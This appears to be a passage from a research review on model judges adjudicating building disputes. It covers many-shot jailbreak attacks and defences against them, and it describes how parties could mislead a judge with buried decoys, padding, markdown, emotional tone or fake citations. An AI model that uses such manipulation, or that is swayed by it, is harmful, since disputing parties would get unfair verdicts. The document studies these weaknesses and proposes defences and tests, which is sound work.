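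*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) proposes adding one short example of a refusal after the attacker's text. The example stays the same length however many examples the attacker uses. With this addition, the average prompt in the tests ranged from 1,647 tokens for a small Llama model to 5,330 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Researchers in 2026 therefore still thought attacks that would fit under a 5,000-word cap were worth defending against. Both this method and the warning put the operator's text at the end, whereas the 20 refusals that did so little came at the beginning. An operator could likewise put its own words after the last submission without burdening the parties.

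Developers have also trained models to resist the attack, though published results on later models are limited. Before announcing its findings, Anthropic put some defences in place and told other developers about the problem. Meta reported that fine-tuning had improved Llama 3.1's resistance, but Kim and colleagues could still jailbreak it. When they compared the small Llama 3.1 model before and after such training, the trained version resisted harmful examples better but was more vulnerable to harmless ones.

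The newest model in these experiments is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, several generations behind the models an adjudication service could use today. The results do not establish how high the curve is for current models. Even whether it is higher or lower than for older models is uncertain, because better training raises the intercept but greater skill at learning from examples steepens the slope.

### A long list of favourable precedents

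A party can put many examples in front of the model without attacking it. Lawyers cite earlier decisions, and they choose the ones that favour their client. A long list of such decisions may work on a model in the same way as a long list of examples. This is an inference from the experiments on in-context learning, which did not use precedents or ask a model to decide disputes.

Al Masoud and colleagues describe how an operator can teach a model judge its task by giving it a few sample inputs, each paired with an evaluation, from which the model infers the pattern to follow. A short case summary closely resembles one of these examples because it pairs a set of facts with a result. If the owner's submission contains 40 summaries in which an owner with defective work paid nothing, the model reads 40 pairs with the same result.

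Precedents are supposed to influence a decision, so a change in the result would not prove that anything had gone wrong. A human judge ought to give more weight to one binding decision on the same clause than to 40 decisions about other contracts. The problem would be a model that responds to the number of cases rather than their relevance. Kim and colleagues found that even repeated examples weakened safeguards, which is a reason to suspect that near-duplicate cases might get weight they shouldn't. But that finding may not carry over to precedents, because a properly described precedent includes the reasons for the decision and the facts that distinguish it, which give the model much more to go on than a bare question and answer.

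A cap would help more here than against a deliberate attack, because case summaries take up room that the party also needs for argument and evidence. A 13,000-word cap would leave room for 86 summaries of 150 words each and nothing else. An owner with twelve defects to prove could spare perhaps 2,000 words, enough for 13 summaries. The contractor, with only an invoice to prove, could fit far more under the same cap. Equal turns should also help, since the other side can cite decisions that went the opposite way and break up the pattern. But the opponent might not have time to find and summarise 40 cases of its own under the AI Arbitrator's short deadlines.

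An operator could test this at little expense on a set of closed cases, holding the facts and arguments fixed while adding 1, 4, 16 and then 64 summaries that favour one side but have no bearing on the legal question. If the results changed with the number of summaries, the operator would have grounds for a separate limit on authorities.

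## Long case files and what happens to a model's accuracy as the record grows

When a party files forty precedents or 2,000 pages of site logs, even in good faith, the model may miss the one email that settles a point. The usual explanation is attention dilution, which a cap on the whole record would reduce. The benefit of a cap depends on how much of this problem remains in current models, and on whether the harm comes from the length of the extra text or its content.

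### How other text draws attention from a passage

Attention is the calculation that sets how much each earlier token contributes to a model's next prediction. The model scores every token for relevance and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, gives the share that goes to the relevant passage as

a = e<sup>s</sup> / (e<sup>s</sup> + Σ e<sup>s<sub>j</sub></sup>)

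Here s is the passage's score, and the s<sub>j</sub> are the scores of everything else. Because the scores are exponents, small differences between them have a large effect on the passage's share. If each unrelated token scored 10 points lower than the passage, it would take about 22,000 of them, or 16,500 words, to halve that share. A single rival passage with the same score would also halve it. Real models make many such calculations side by side, so the example shows only the direction of the effect.

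Liu tested five small open models by hiding a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text and asking for the code. Neutral text (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) barely reduced accuracy. One model still answered at least 96% of questions correctly with 32,000 tokens of neutral text. When Liu filled the same space with sentences of the same form, some of which gave the river a different code, that model's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. The contradictory sentences caused most of the drop. In texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, accuracy stayed at 97% or higher when the added sentences were only about other objects.

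The question did not tell the model which of two codes for the river was correct, so some of the loss of accuracy was unavoidable. In a dispute, the parties contradict each other on purpose, and the model has to decide which account the evidence supports. Liu's experiment is therefore better evidence that unrelated text does little harm to accuracy than that contradictions do severe harm.

### The older experiments

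The best-known early result comes from *Lost in the Middle* (2023), in which Liu, Lin and colleagues gave models a question with 10, 20 or 30 short passages, only one of which held the answer, and varied that passage's position. Accuracy was highest when it came at the beginning or the end. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of questions correctly when given only the right passage and 56.1% when given none. With 20 or 30 passages and the right one in the middle, it did worse than with none. The 20-passage prompts fitted within the model's 4,000-token window, and a version with a larger window did no better on them.

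*HELMET* (2024) extended the test to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best with text at the end of the input, and often did better with the middle of a long input than with its start. If an operator's software puts submissions in filing order, this favours whoever files last.

*Context Rot* (2025), a study by the AI retrieval company Chroma, found no notable difference when a sentence was moved among 11 positions in the input. The study covered 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, at eight input lengths. Accuracy fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the wording of the question was less like the wording of the answer. That is a worry for disputes, because a clause about "workmanlike finish" may decide a question about a cracked step without mentioning cracks or steps.

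In Chroma's most realistic test, models answered 306 questions about long chat histories, using either the full history (about 113,000 tokens) or an extract of the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). Every model did better on the extracts. The gap was widest for the Claude models, largely because they often declined to answer. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the dates it needed were missing, although the history contained them. An adjudicator that made this mistake would find a fact unproved, and the party with the burden of proof would lose on that point.

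According to *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), five models' performance on mathematics, question answering and coding fell by 13.9% to 85% as inputs grew, even when the models could retrieve everything relevant. The drop was similar when the evidence came immediately before the question. Asking the models to recite the evidence before solving a problem helped.

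Liu disputes part of this. One of the study's tests hides the added text from the model's attention but leaves a gap in the numbering of positions. When Liu repeated this test on a search task with 32,000 tokens, one model was right about half the time with the text hidden and at least 96% of the time with the same text visible. The gap therefore seems to cause the errors in search tasks. On general-knowledge exam questions, though, 4,096 tokens of visible blank space cut the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, so length can still reduce accuracy on some tasks.

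### How much remains in 2026

The newest models have almost no trouble with simple search. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, reports a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous flagship, on a test in which a model must reproduce one particular answer from a long conversation containing eight similar ones. The scores are OpenAI's own and are the best at any reasoning setting.

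Unrelated padding also has little effect on strong models' accuracy on harder tasks. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) surrounded abstract reasoning puzzles with unsolved puzzles of the same family. Accuracy fell slightly when the number of extra puzzles rose from 400 to 3,200, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even the shorter prompts held nearly 99,000 tokens, so the comparison can't detect any loss that occurs below that length.

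Results for a wider range of models are worse. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models at two input lengths. One model lost no accuracy at the longer length, but the median loss was more than 10 percentage points. Much of the loss came from made-up answers. Llama 3.3 70B made up answers about things that were not in the documents 42% of the time at the shorter length and 54% at the longer.

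| Task | Model | Input length in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one of eight similar answers | GPT-6 Astra | 256K–512K, then 512K–1M | 100.0%, then 96.3% |
| Find one of eight similar answers | GPT-5.6 Sol | 256K–512K, then 512K–1M | 91.5%, then 73.8% |
| Puzzles among unsolved puzzles | GPT-5.5 | 99K, then 791K | 44.2%, then 42.0% |
| Puzzles among unsolved puzzles | GPT-5.4 | 99K, then 791K | 28.2%, then 24.6% |
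| Questions about documents | Median of 26 models | 32K, then 128K | down 10.4 points |

The effect is still large when a model has to tell a passage from near-copies of it. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) gave models about 128,000 tokens of random words and asked for the only five consecutive words in alphabetical order. Claude Opus 4.6 found them 97% of the time. After they scattered eight decoys through the list, each with one pair of words out of order, its accuracy fell to 1%. When they put the same decoys next to the right answer, its accuracy returned to 98%.

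Those figures overstate the danger for real files. With lists of words drawn from real documents, Opus 4.6 scored 61% without decoys, 49% with scattered decoys and 93% with clustered ones. Each answer, including its reasoning, was also limited to 16,000 tokens, and running out of room was the main cause of failure. Without decoys, GPT-5.4 scored 62% under that limit and 92% under a limit eight times as high. Both models are several releases old, and GPT-6 Astra might well do better.

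Models also still struggle with multi-step reasoning. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), GPT-5.5 stayed accurate on logic problems up to 16 steps deep and declined at 20 to 22, while Claude Opus 4.7 dropped sharply between 14 and 16. The inputs stayed well within the models' context windows but grew with the number of steps, so the effects of length and difficulty are hard to separate. *CL-bench* (2026) has the same limitation. Most models solved 25–35% of tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens and 5–10% with contexts above 32,000, but applying knowledge from a long document is harder in itself.

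For a dispute service that uses a top model, a few hundred thousand tokens of unrelated text are probably a minor problem, but a record that is full of similar documents or requires a long chain of inferences is still a serious one.

### Model judges on long texts

In these tests, models find or solve something, whereas an adjudicator evaluates what other people wrote. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of evaluation in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*. They collected six datasets of texts averaging about 9,250 tokens and compared model judges with human experts. Across eight judge configurations and four ways of prompting, the judges agreed with the experts 56% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing between two texts.

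To see the effect of length, they took four of the stronger judges (Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6), sorted each dataset by length and divided it into quarters. Accuracy fell as the texts got longer on only three of the six:

| Texts the models judged | Average length in tokens | Accuracy from the shortest quarter to the longest |
|---|---|---|
| Research reports in Chinese and English | 10,131 | falls |
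| Scientific surveys | 28,758 | falls |
| Analyses with an answer to check | 3,053 | falls |
| Research reports in Chinese | 18,013 | highest around the second quarter |
| Creative writing | 3,509 | does not fall; some judges improve |
| Medical reviews | 4,764 | no clear pattern |

Text length does not explain which datasets show the decline, because the analyses are the shortest on average and still show it. They are also the closest to adjudication, since the judge has to check whether a conclusion is correct. But the quarters contain different texts, and harder problems may produce longer analyses. An experiment that lengthened the same text would be better evidence.

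When the judges of those analyses also received a reference answer, their average agreement with the experts rose from 55% to 82%, a larger gain than brevity seems to bring. A dispute has no reference answer, though a contract clause or a building code can sometimes partly substitute for one.

One of Chen and colleagues' cases shows how a long submission can mislead. A user had asked how to simulate an electric field on a catalyst whose orientation was uncertain. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens on related topics and spent only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, and the human score was 5.87. An owner could do the same with a long, well-organised account of roofing standards that barely mentions whether this joint leaks. (A preference for longer texts as such is a related bias, which the next section takes up.)

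### Honest bulk, burying and missing text

A model can miss a passage because the case file is long, because the other side has hidden the passage among decoys, or because the software never passed it to the model. Length caps affect each of these problems differently.

A real case can produce a long record without any padding. The 2026 results suggest that a strong model will cope if most of that record is unrelated to the passage that matters. Building records are rarely like that. Thirty site logs may mention the same roof joint on thirty dates, and only one may record the repair. An owner who files all thirty has done nothing wrong, but the logs are nearly identical. A cap would force the owner to choose among them, which might help the model, but the owner has little reason to keep the log that records the repair.

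A party that wants to hide the opponent's proof would do better to add look-alikes than simply to add more text. Chroma's researchers wrote such distractors. When the question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, for example, one distractor gave advice from a college professor. A single distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. In a dispute, the equivalent might be an inspection report on a different joint or an early draft of the completion certificate. Such documents need little space. Jain and Velingker's eight decoys took up about 40 words in a list of about 26,000, so an ordinary length cap would not keep out a comparable set. A cap would leave less text to scatter the decoys in, which may help, since the same decoys did no harm when placed beside the answer.

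Text can also be lost before the model reads the record. If the record is too long for the context window, the request may fail, as happened to some of Chen and colleagues' judges, or the software may cut off the end. Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens and the software puts the claimant's 150,000 tokens before the respondent's 100,000. The cut would remove half of the respondent's submission and none of the claimant's. A cap of 90,000 tokens each would prevent this and leave room for the model's answer. Software that refuses to proceed with an incomplete record would also prevent the one-sided loss.

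Many systems avoid the window problem through retrieval. They split documents into chunks and pass the model only those that best match the question. If the software passes on the best 20 chunks regardless of who filed them, a party that files ten versions of the same allegation can take most of the places. A fixed number of places for each party would prevent this better than a length cap. Each chunk also needs a label showing its source. *Augmented Question-guided Retrieval (AQgR) of Indian Case Law* (2025) describes the problem of a model that cannot identify which judgment a chunk came from. In a dispute, such a model might mistake the contractor's denial for the owner's admission.

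No published experiment appears to vary the length of the record in a dispute between two opposing parties. Pawar and colleagues come closest, because their models weigh both sides' positions, but they study how models identify the stronger party. *LexPilot* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash on Chinese civil cases. Average scores were lower in types of case where judgments cite more legal provisions, but the number of provisions measures legal complexity rather than record length. The models were also advising laypeople, with no opponent. Any claim here about burying evidence in a dispute is therefore an inference from simpler tasks.

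### 90,000 tokens against 10,000

Suppose the owner files 90,000 tokens about the twelve defects and the contractor files 10,000, including an email in which the owner accepted the roof joint. The table compares no cap, a cap of 10,000 tokens on everything each party files, and the same cap on argument only. Under the third rule, the owner moves the rest of its material into exhibits. The last two rows use the formula for attention shares and the earlier assumption that unrelated tokens score 10 points below the email. The ten rival passages are in the owner's filing under every rule.

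| | No cap | Cap on everything | Cap on argument only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record | 100,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
| Contractor's part of the record | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Email's share of attention, no rivals | 18% | 52% | 18% |
| Email's share of attention, ten rivals | 6% | 8% | 6% |

The cap on everything almost triples the email's share when the rest of the record is unrelated to it. That row probably overstates the benefit, because even Liu's small models could handle 32,000 tokens of neutral text. With ten rival passages, the same cap raises the share by only two points, because the owner cuts 80,000 tokens but keeps the few hundred that compete with the email.

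A cap that applies only to argument changes none of the four rows. It may still spare the contractor some reading, if long exhibits are easier to skim than long argument, but an operator that exempts exhibits can't expect the cap to reduce dilution or free up places in a retrieval system.

The owner may also have had good reasons for filing so much. At 7,500 tokens per defect, enough for a few reports and a repair estimate, twelve defects take up 90,000 tokens. Under the full cap, the owner has about 830 tokens, or 625 words, per defect, while the contractor loses nothing.

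### Reading one issue at a time

An operator can divide a long record by issue instead of shortening it. The model judges one defect at a time, first the roof joint, then the cracked step, and so on, using a short extract from each side. With 1,000 tokens a side, it reads 2,000 tokens for each defect and 24,000 for all twelve. The owner can still file everything, and the human reviewer can check an extract against the originals.

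The evidence for a separate extract on each defect is stronger than the evidence for an overall cap. Jain and Velingker's models recovered when the decoys sat next to the answer, roughly as they would if competing documents about one defect appeared together. In Chroma's tests, every model did better with extracts than with full histories. A limit on each extract also makes it harder to bury evidence. Ten rival passages of 100 tokens would take up a tenth of the owner's space under a 10,000-token cap, but they would fill a 1,000-token extract on the roof joint and leave the owner no room to prove that it leaks.

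These experiments make the method look better than it would in a live dispute, because the researchers already knew which text was relevant. In a live dispute, someone has to choose the extracts, and a model that writes them as summaries may drop the detail that matters. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that frontier models lose little or no accuracy on a broad range of long tasks when software frequently condenses what they have read. But OpenAI warns that each round of condensing can leave out details, and the researchers who padded puzzles with other puzzles found that repeatedly condensing a model's past experience did far more damage than the extra length. Extracts that quote the documents word for word would be safer than summaries.

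Letting each party choose its own extracts avoids that problem but brings back some of the unfairness of a cap, since a defect that needs three expert reports gets the same 1,000 tokens as a cracked step. A party without a lawyer may also choose badly. The operator could have the model search the full record for each issue and add passages the parties left out, with an equal allowance for each side. At OpenAI's price of $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, reading all 100,000 tokens once for each of the twelve defects would cost $12.

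Some evidence bears on more than one issue. If the owner moved in and used the house for a year without complaint, that weakens all twelve allegations, and the contractor should not have to repeat it in every extract. Each side therefore needs a short general statement that the model reads with every issue. A defect missing from the list of issues gets no extract, so the parties need to see and correct the list before the model starts judging, as the American Arbitration Association already allows them to do with its summary of the key issues.

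## Model judges that prefer the longer answer

A model can find every relevant passage in two submissions and still favour one of them for its length. To measure this length preference, researchers collect pairs of texts in which people have already marked the better one, then split the judge's accuracy by which text is longer:

length preference = accuracy when the better text is longer − accuracy when the better text is shorter

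*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) measures length preference in models that judge answers about images. It subtracts a judge's accuracy when the better text is shorter from its accuracy when the better text is longer, so a judge that scores 60% and 90% has a length preference of 30 points. A judge that ignores length scores zero, but so does one that guesses, so the figure means little without the overall accuracy. If the people who marked the texts also liked long answers, the figure understates the judge's preference.

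### Reworded lists and spoken answers

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran a well-known early test of whether model judges favor longer answers in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each rated the padded answer higher in 21 of the 23 cases. GPT-4, the strongest of the three judges, did so in only two.

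Later researchers compared models with people. Du, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MTalk-Bench*, had both judge pairs of spoken replies and counted how often each chose the longer one:

| Judge | Chose the longer reply | Chose the shorter reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 58.6% | 41.4% | +17.3 |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 57.1% | 42.9% | +14.2 |
| People | 56.5% | 43.5% | +12.9 |
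| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.0% | 48.0% | +4.1 |

Du and colleagues conclude that model judges overvalue length more than people do. Their result for Qwen-Omni-Turbo fits this, with a length preference of +17.3 against +12.9 for the human judges, but Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured length much less than the human judges did. Even for Qwen the evidence is weak, because the 95% confidence intervals for its 58.6% and the human judges' 56.5% overlap.

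An unbiased judge can also show such a difference. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time regardless of length, and the better reply is the longer one in 60% of pairs. The judge will choose the longer reply in 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of pairs, a difference of 12 points, which is almost the human figure. The count matches the accuracy gap defined above only if the better reply is longer in exactly half the pairs.

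### Padding and completeness

A longer submission may contain more substance or more padding. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, built two sets of pairs to test these cases separately. In the first, a model expanded 50 short answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts. Neither version is better, so a fair judge should call a tie or choose each equally often. The padding score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer text minus the share in which it chose the shorter. The second set pairs 25 complete answers, averaging 485 words, with copies cut to about 180 words, so the longer text is better.

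| Judge | Padding score | Padding score when told to reason step by step | Preferred the complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 100% |

All five judges could recognise a complete answer, but three of them also rewarded padding. GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 marked padding down, though its score of −0.12 could be chance. A judge choosing at random on each of the 50 pairs would typically score within 0.14 of zero, so a score of +0.40 is almost certainly not chance. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original, and Soumik scored those pairs by whichever text was actually longer.

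Step-by-step reasoning raised the padding scores of four judges and lowered none. It also raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences on a standard set of chatbot comparisons from 58.0% to 65.2%. An operator who asks for step-by-step reasoning to improve accuracy may therefore also make the judge favor padding more.

These tests date from April to June 2025, so the judges are old by now, and the padded answers were shorter than a page. The second set is more encouraging for the owner with twelve defects, because a judge that prefers complete answers should give the owner credit for the extra evidence.

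### Judges of late 2026

Newer judges resist plain padding better. *To Jev or Not to Jev?* (Subramanian, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, along with 14 decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer without writing text. Lengthening the worse of two answers changed 3% of verdicts for GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5, and 6% for Haiku 5.5. The prompt told every judge not to reward length, formatting or a confident tone for its own sake, so a service that omits that instruction might see more verdicts change.

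The gap is larger when the worse answer is more elaborate, which usually means longer and more heavily formatted. In those cases, GPT-5.6 without reasoning was about 9 to 11 points less accurate than when the better answer was the more elaborate one, and Haiku 5.5 was 15 to 19 points less accurate. These are ranges because the study's tables give two figures for each model. The decision models were 13 to 33 points less accurate.

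How the operator asks the question matters a great deal. The decision model Jev lost 13 points when it chose between two answers, but none when it checked whether each answer's conclusion matched a reference solution. For pplx-decider, another decision model, a list of specific yes-or-no questions cut the loss from 23 points to 10. A dispute has no reference solution, but an operator can still replace "Which submission is better?" with "Has the owner shown that this joint leaks?" Reading one issue at a time makes such questions easy to write and also limits the accuracy lost in long records.

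Some changed verdicts are only the ordinary variation between repeated runs. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore send the original prompt twice and subtract:

excess = share of verdicts that change after padding − share that change after plain repetition

Lukassen and colleagues compare how often a judge's verdicts change after padding and after repetition. If 8% change after padding and 5% after repetition, the excess is 3 points. They call a judge biased only when they are confident that the excess is above 5 points. GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5, which changed 3% of their verdicts in total, would pass that test for padding. Lukassen and colleagues also pad the better answer, which exposes judges that dislike padding. Such a judge would look perfect if only the worse answer were padded.

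An operator could test its judge for length bias on closed cases by padding one side's submission, then the other's, and rerunning each original case. It should use submissions of realistic length, because results on 178-word answers may not carry over to 3,000-word briefs.

### Correcting for length after the verdict

Benchmark designers have an alternative to a cap: they let everyone write as much as they like and remove the effect of length statistically. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) did this in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. AlpacaEval is a benchmark that ranks chatbots by how often a model judge prefers their answers to a baseline chatbot's on 805 instructions. Their regression predicts the judge's choice:

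log(p / (1 − p)) = (θ<sub>m</sub> − θ<sub>b</sub>) + φ tanh(d / s) + (ψ<sub>m</sub> − ψ<sub>b</sub>)γ<sub>x</sub>

Here p is the probability that the judge prefers chatbot m's answer to baseline b's. The first term is the difference in quality between m and b. In the middle term, d is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of such differences across the benchmark, and φ is the strength of the judge's preference for length. The tanh function maps d / s to a value between −1 and 1, so each further word counts for less. The last term allows for instructions that are harder for one chatbot than for the other. After fitting the model, Dubois and colleagues set d to zero and recompute p for every instruction. The average is the win rate the chatbot would have had with answers as long as the baseline's.

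Suppose chatbot m is somewhat worse, with a quality difference of −0.4, φ is 1, and m's answer is one standard deviation longer. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the right side without the last term is 0.36, and the judge prefers m's answer 59% of the time. With d set to zero, the right side is −0.4 and the judge prefers m's answer 40% of the time, so m seemed to be winning only because its answer was longer.

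The correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with a leaderboard of human votes from 0.94 to 0.98. It also made the score harder to manipulate. When the researchers told one chatbot to be concise or verbose, its raw win rate ranged from 23% to 64%, while its corrected rate ranged from 42% to 52%.

This works for thousands of comparisons because φ and s are estimated from those comparisons. A single dispute has only one verdict and one difference in length, which is too little to estimate either value. An operator could use values estimated from earlier disputes, but parties with stronger cases may have written more in those, and the regression would then attribute part of the effect of a stronger case to length.

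Errors in φ also matter more in a single case than in an average over 805 instructions, where values that are too high for some and too low for others largely cancel. In a dispute, an error can decide who pays. Suppose the judge gives the owner a 60% chance of being right, and the owner filed 3,000 words to the contractor's 900. With φ at 1 and s at 1,000 words, both assumed, the correction lowers the owner's chance to 36%. The owner would lose because of how much it filed, although the judge had found nothing wrong with the evidence, and no reasoned award could justify that. The regression is still useful for audits, where the operator could run it over several hundred closed cases to check whether verdicts follow length more closely than they should.

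### How far a cap narrows the gap

A cap sets only a maximum, so submissions can still differ in length. The table uses the same assumed values of φ and s. In this example, the contractor files 900 words, the owner would like to file 9,000, and the merits are even, so an unbiased judge would give each side a 50% chance.

| Cap | Owner files | Difference in length | Owner's words per defect | Owner's chance of winning |
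|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 | 8,100 | 750 | 73% |
| 3,000 words | 3,000 | 2,100 | 250 | 73% |
| 1,200 words | 1,200 | 300 | 100 | 57% |
| 900 words | 900 | 0 | 75 | 50% |

The 3,000-word cap removes two-thirds of the owner's text and almost none of the advantage from its length, because tanh has already levelled off at a difference of 2,100 words. But if s were 5,000 words, the cap would cut the owner's chance from 72% to 60%. The experiments on short answers can't show which value of s is closer to the truth for legal submissions.

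Whatever the value of s, a cap alone closes the gap only if it is no higher than the length the briefer party would have chosen anyway. Here that is 900 words, or 75 per defect. The contractor could also close the gap by writing up to the limit, and a well-advised contractor would do so if it suspected that the model favored longer submissions. This would lengthen the contractor's half of the record, even though the cap was meant to shorten the record.

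### Forcing both sides to the same length

An operator could instead require equal length, but the contractor would probably pad its submission to match the owner's 3,000 words. A judge that behaves like Llama 3.3 70B would reward the padding, while one that behaves like Claude Sonnet 4 might penalize it.

If the owner has to cut its submission to 900 words, it loses 70% of its text. Soumik cut complete answers by less than that, and the judges preferred the uncut versions at least 88% of the time. The owner would be submitting the cut version, and a good judge would hold the missing evidence against the owner even though the rule had stopped it from filing that evidence.

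Equalising length also leaves much of the underlying preference in place. Zou and colleagues tested whether judges favour the more informative answer, meaning one that adds explanation, facts or context to a minimal reply. As with length preference, they calculated the gap by taking accuracy when the better answer is the more informative one and subtracting accuracy when it is the less informative one. For GPT-4o, the gap on one benchmark was 59.0 points before they equalised the lengths of the answers and 44.6 after. Across four judges and two benchmarks, equalising length removed between 17% and 39% of the gap.

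One of their examples shows why the remainder is a worry. The task was to name a park from a photograph that did not show the name. One answer said that the name was not visible. The other gave a name and claimed that it was inscribed on a bench. The judge preferred the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, correctly replied that the photograph did not give it. In a dispute, the contractor might write that it has no record of when the step cracked, while the owner gives an exact date without evidence. The judge could still favor the made-up date even if both submissions were the same length.

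These judges were given images, which they largely ignored. An adjudicator of documents may check claims more carefully, but Zou and colleagues' remedy would still suit a dispute. The judge first corrects the candidate answers against the image, removing claims the image doesn't support, and then compares the originals with the corrected version. This cut the preference for informative answers by up to 17%. An adjudicator could check each side's factual claims against the exhibits before weighing them, without limiting the length of either submission.

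### Citations, tone and formatting

A fake citation can be shorter than this sentence, so it fits under any practical cap. When Subramanian used versions of the worse answer with an invented book or web reference added, between 27% and 33% of verdicts changed. That held for all the text-writing judges, including Opus 5.5 with extended reasoning. (A third version, with an invented quotation, is unreliable because most of the rewrites also altered the substance.)

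The 30% figure for fake citations counts changed verdicts in either direction, although the judges had picked the better answer in 85% to 89% of unaltered pairs, so most changes probably favoured the answer with the fake reference. Subramanian did not repeat the prompts to these judges, so an unknown share of the changes is ordinary variation. The citation and padding tests both come from CALM, a public collection of bias tests, but the padding test uses questions with definite answers, while the citation test uses open-ended requests, on which verdicts may be easier to overturn. Fake citations are therefore probably more dangerous than padding, but by less than the 30% and 3% figures suggest.

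An adjudicator has to weigh legal authorities, so it can't simply ignore citations. The better defence is for the operator to look up each one in a legal database and flag those that don't exist. This doesn't count toward either party's word limit. It won't catch a party misdescribing a real decision, so the opponent still needs a turn to point that out.

A confident tone has little effect on strong judges. Subramanian tested wrong answers with an added claim that the writer had checked every step against the official solution. The claim overturned about 1% or fewer of the correct verdicts from GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5, and 5% of those from Haiku 5.5. Decision models varied more. A note to the evaluator that the answer had already been verified overturned none of the most robust model's correct verdicts and 49% of the weakest model's.

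Emotional tone had a much larger effect, and it hurt the side that used it. When the better answer was angry, fearful or sad, between 58% and 91% of the text-writing judges' verdicts changed. Lukassen and colleagues report that similar rewriting cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. But in this part of CALM, both answers are correct and complete, and one is better only because it is clearer and more coherent. An angry rewrite may make it less clear and coherent, in which case the judge is right to change its verdict. The effect should be smaller in a dispute, where the two sides differ on much more than clarity, but it is still a risk for a homeowner without a lawyer who writes angrily about the roof while the contractor's lawyer stays calm.

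Formatting is the easiest of these cues to remove. Soumik gave judges pairs of texts with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, a simple notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. On a scale where zero means no preference and +1 means always choosing markdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76, Claude Sonnet 4 +0.68, Llama 3.3 70B +0.40 and GPT-4o +0.10. The preference was strong for factual questions and weak for creative writing, which is a problem for disputes over facts. On 30 of the pairs, two human readers chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human comparison is small, and one of the readers was Soumik.

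The remedy is an equal-format rule. The operator can convert both submissions to plain text or give both parties the same template. A template is better for the owner, who has twelve defects to list and so needs a table more than the contractor, who has one invoice. The contractor can respond to each defect in the same table.

Lukassen and colleagues found that most of these cues overturned verdicts mainly when the decision model was already unsure. An operator could therefore focus its checks on close disputes, rerunning them with the formatting removed, unverified citations deleted and angry passages reworded neutrally. If the result changes, the operator could send the case to the human arbitrator with both versions attached.

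## AI debate experiments with fixed turns and word limits

AI debate experiments are the closest to a dispute in which the parties respond to each other, unlike the tests of padding and formatting, where judges compared two finished texts. Two language models argue for opposite answers to a question, usually with the same number of turns and the same word limit. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, then picks an answer.

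Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They assumed that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie, so an honest debater should usually win. Most of the experiments use questions with known answers, so researchers can count the judge's mistakes under a fixed format.

### Accuracy with and without a debate

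In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens. Two copies of the same model read the story and argued for different answers, while the judge saw only their arguments. In each of three rounds, both debaters wrote at the same time, having read only the earlier rounds. Each could write at most 150 words per round, so a full transcript had at most 900. Debaters could quote the story, and software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly.

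The researchers compared debate with three other arrangements. In the simplest, the judge saw only the question and the two answers. In consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question it. The consultant had 300 words a turn, so that the judge read as much as in a debate. In the third, a model judge read the whole story.

| What the judge had | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
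|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| One model arguing for one answer | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | not tested |

Debate helped a great deal, but less than reading the story did. A dispute service whose model can read the exhibits therefore has a better source than the parties' arguments, at least when the exhibits are as short as these stories.

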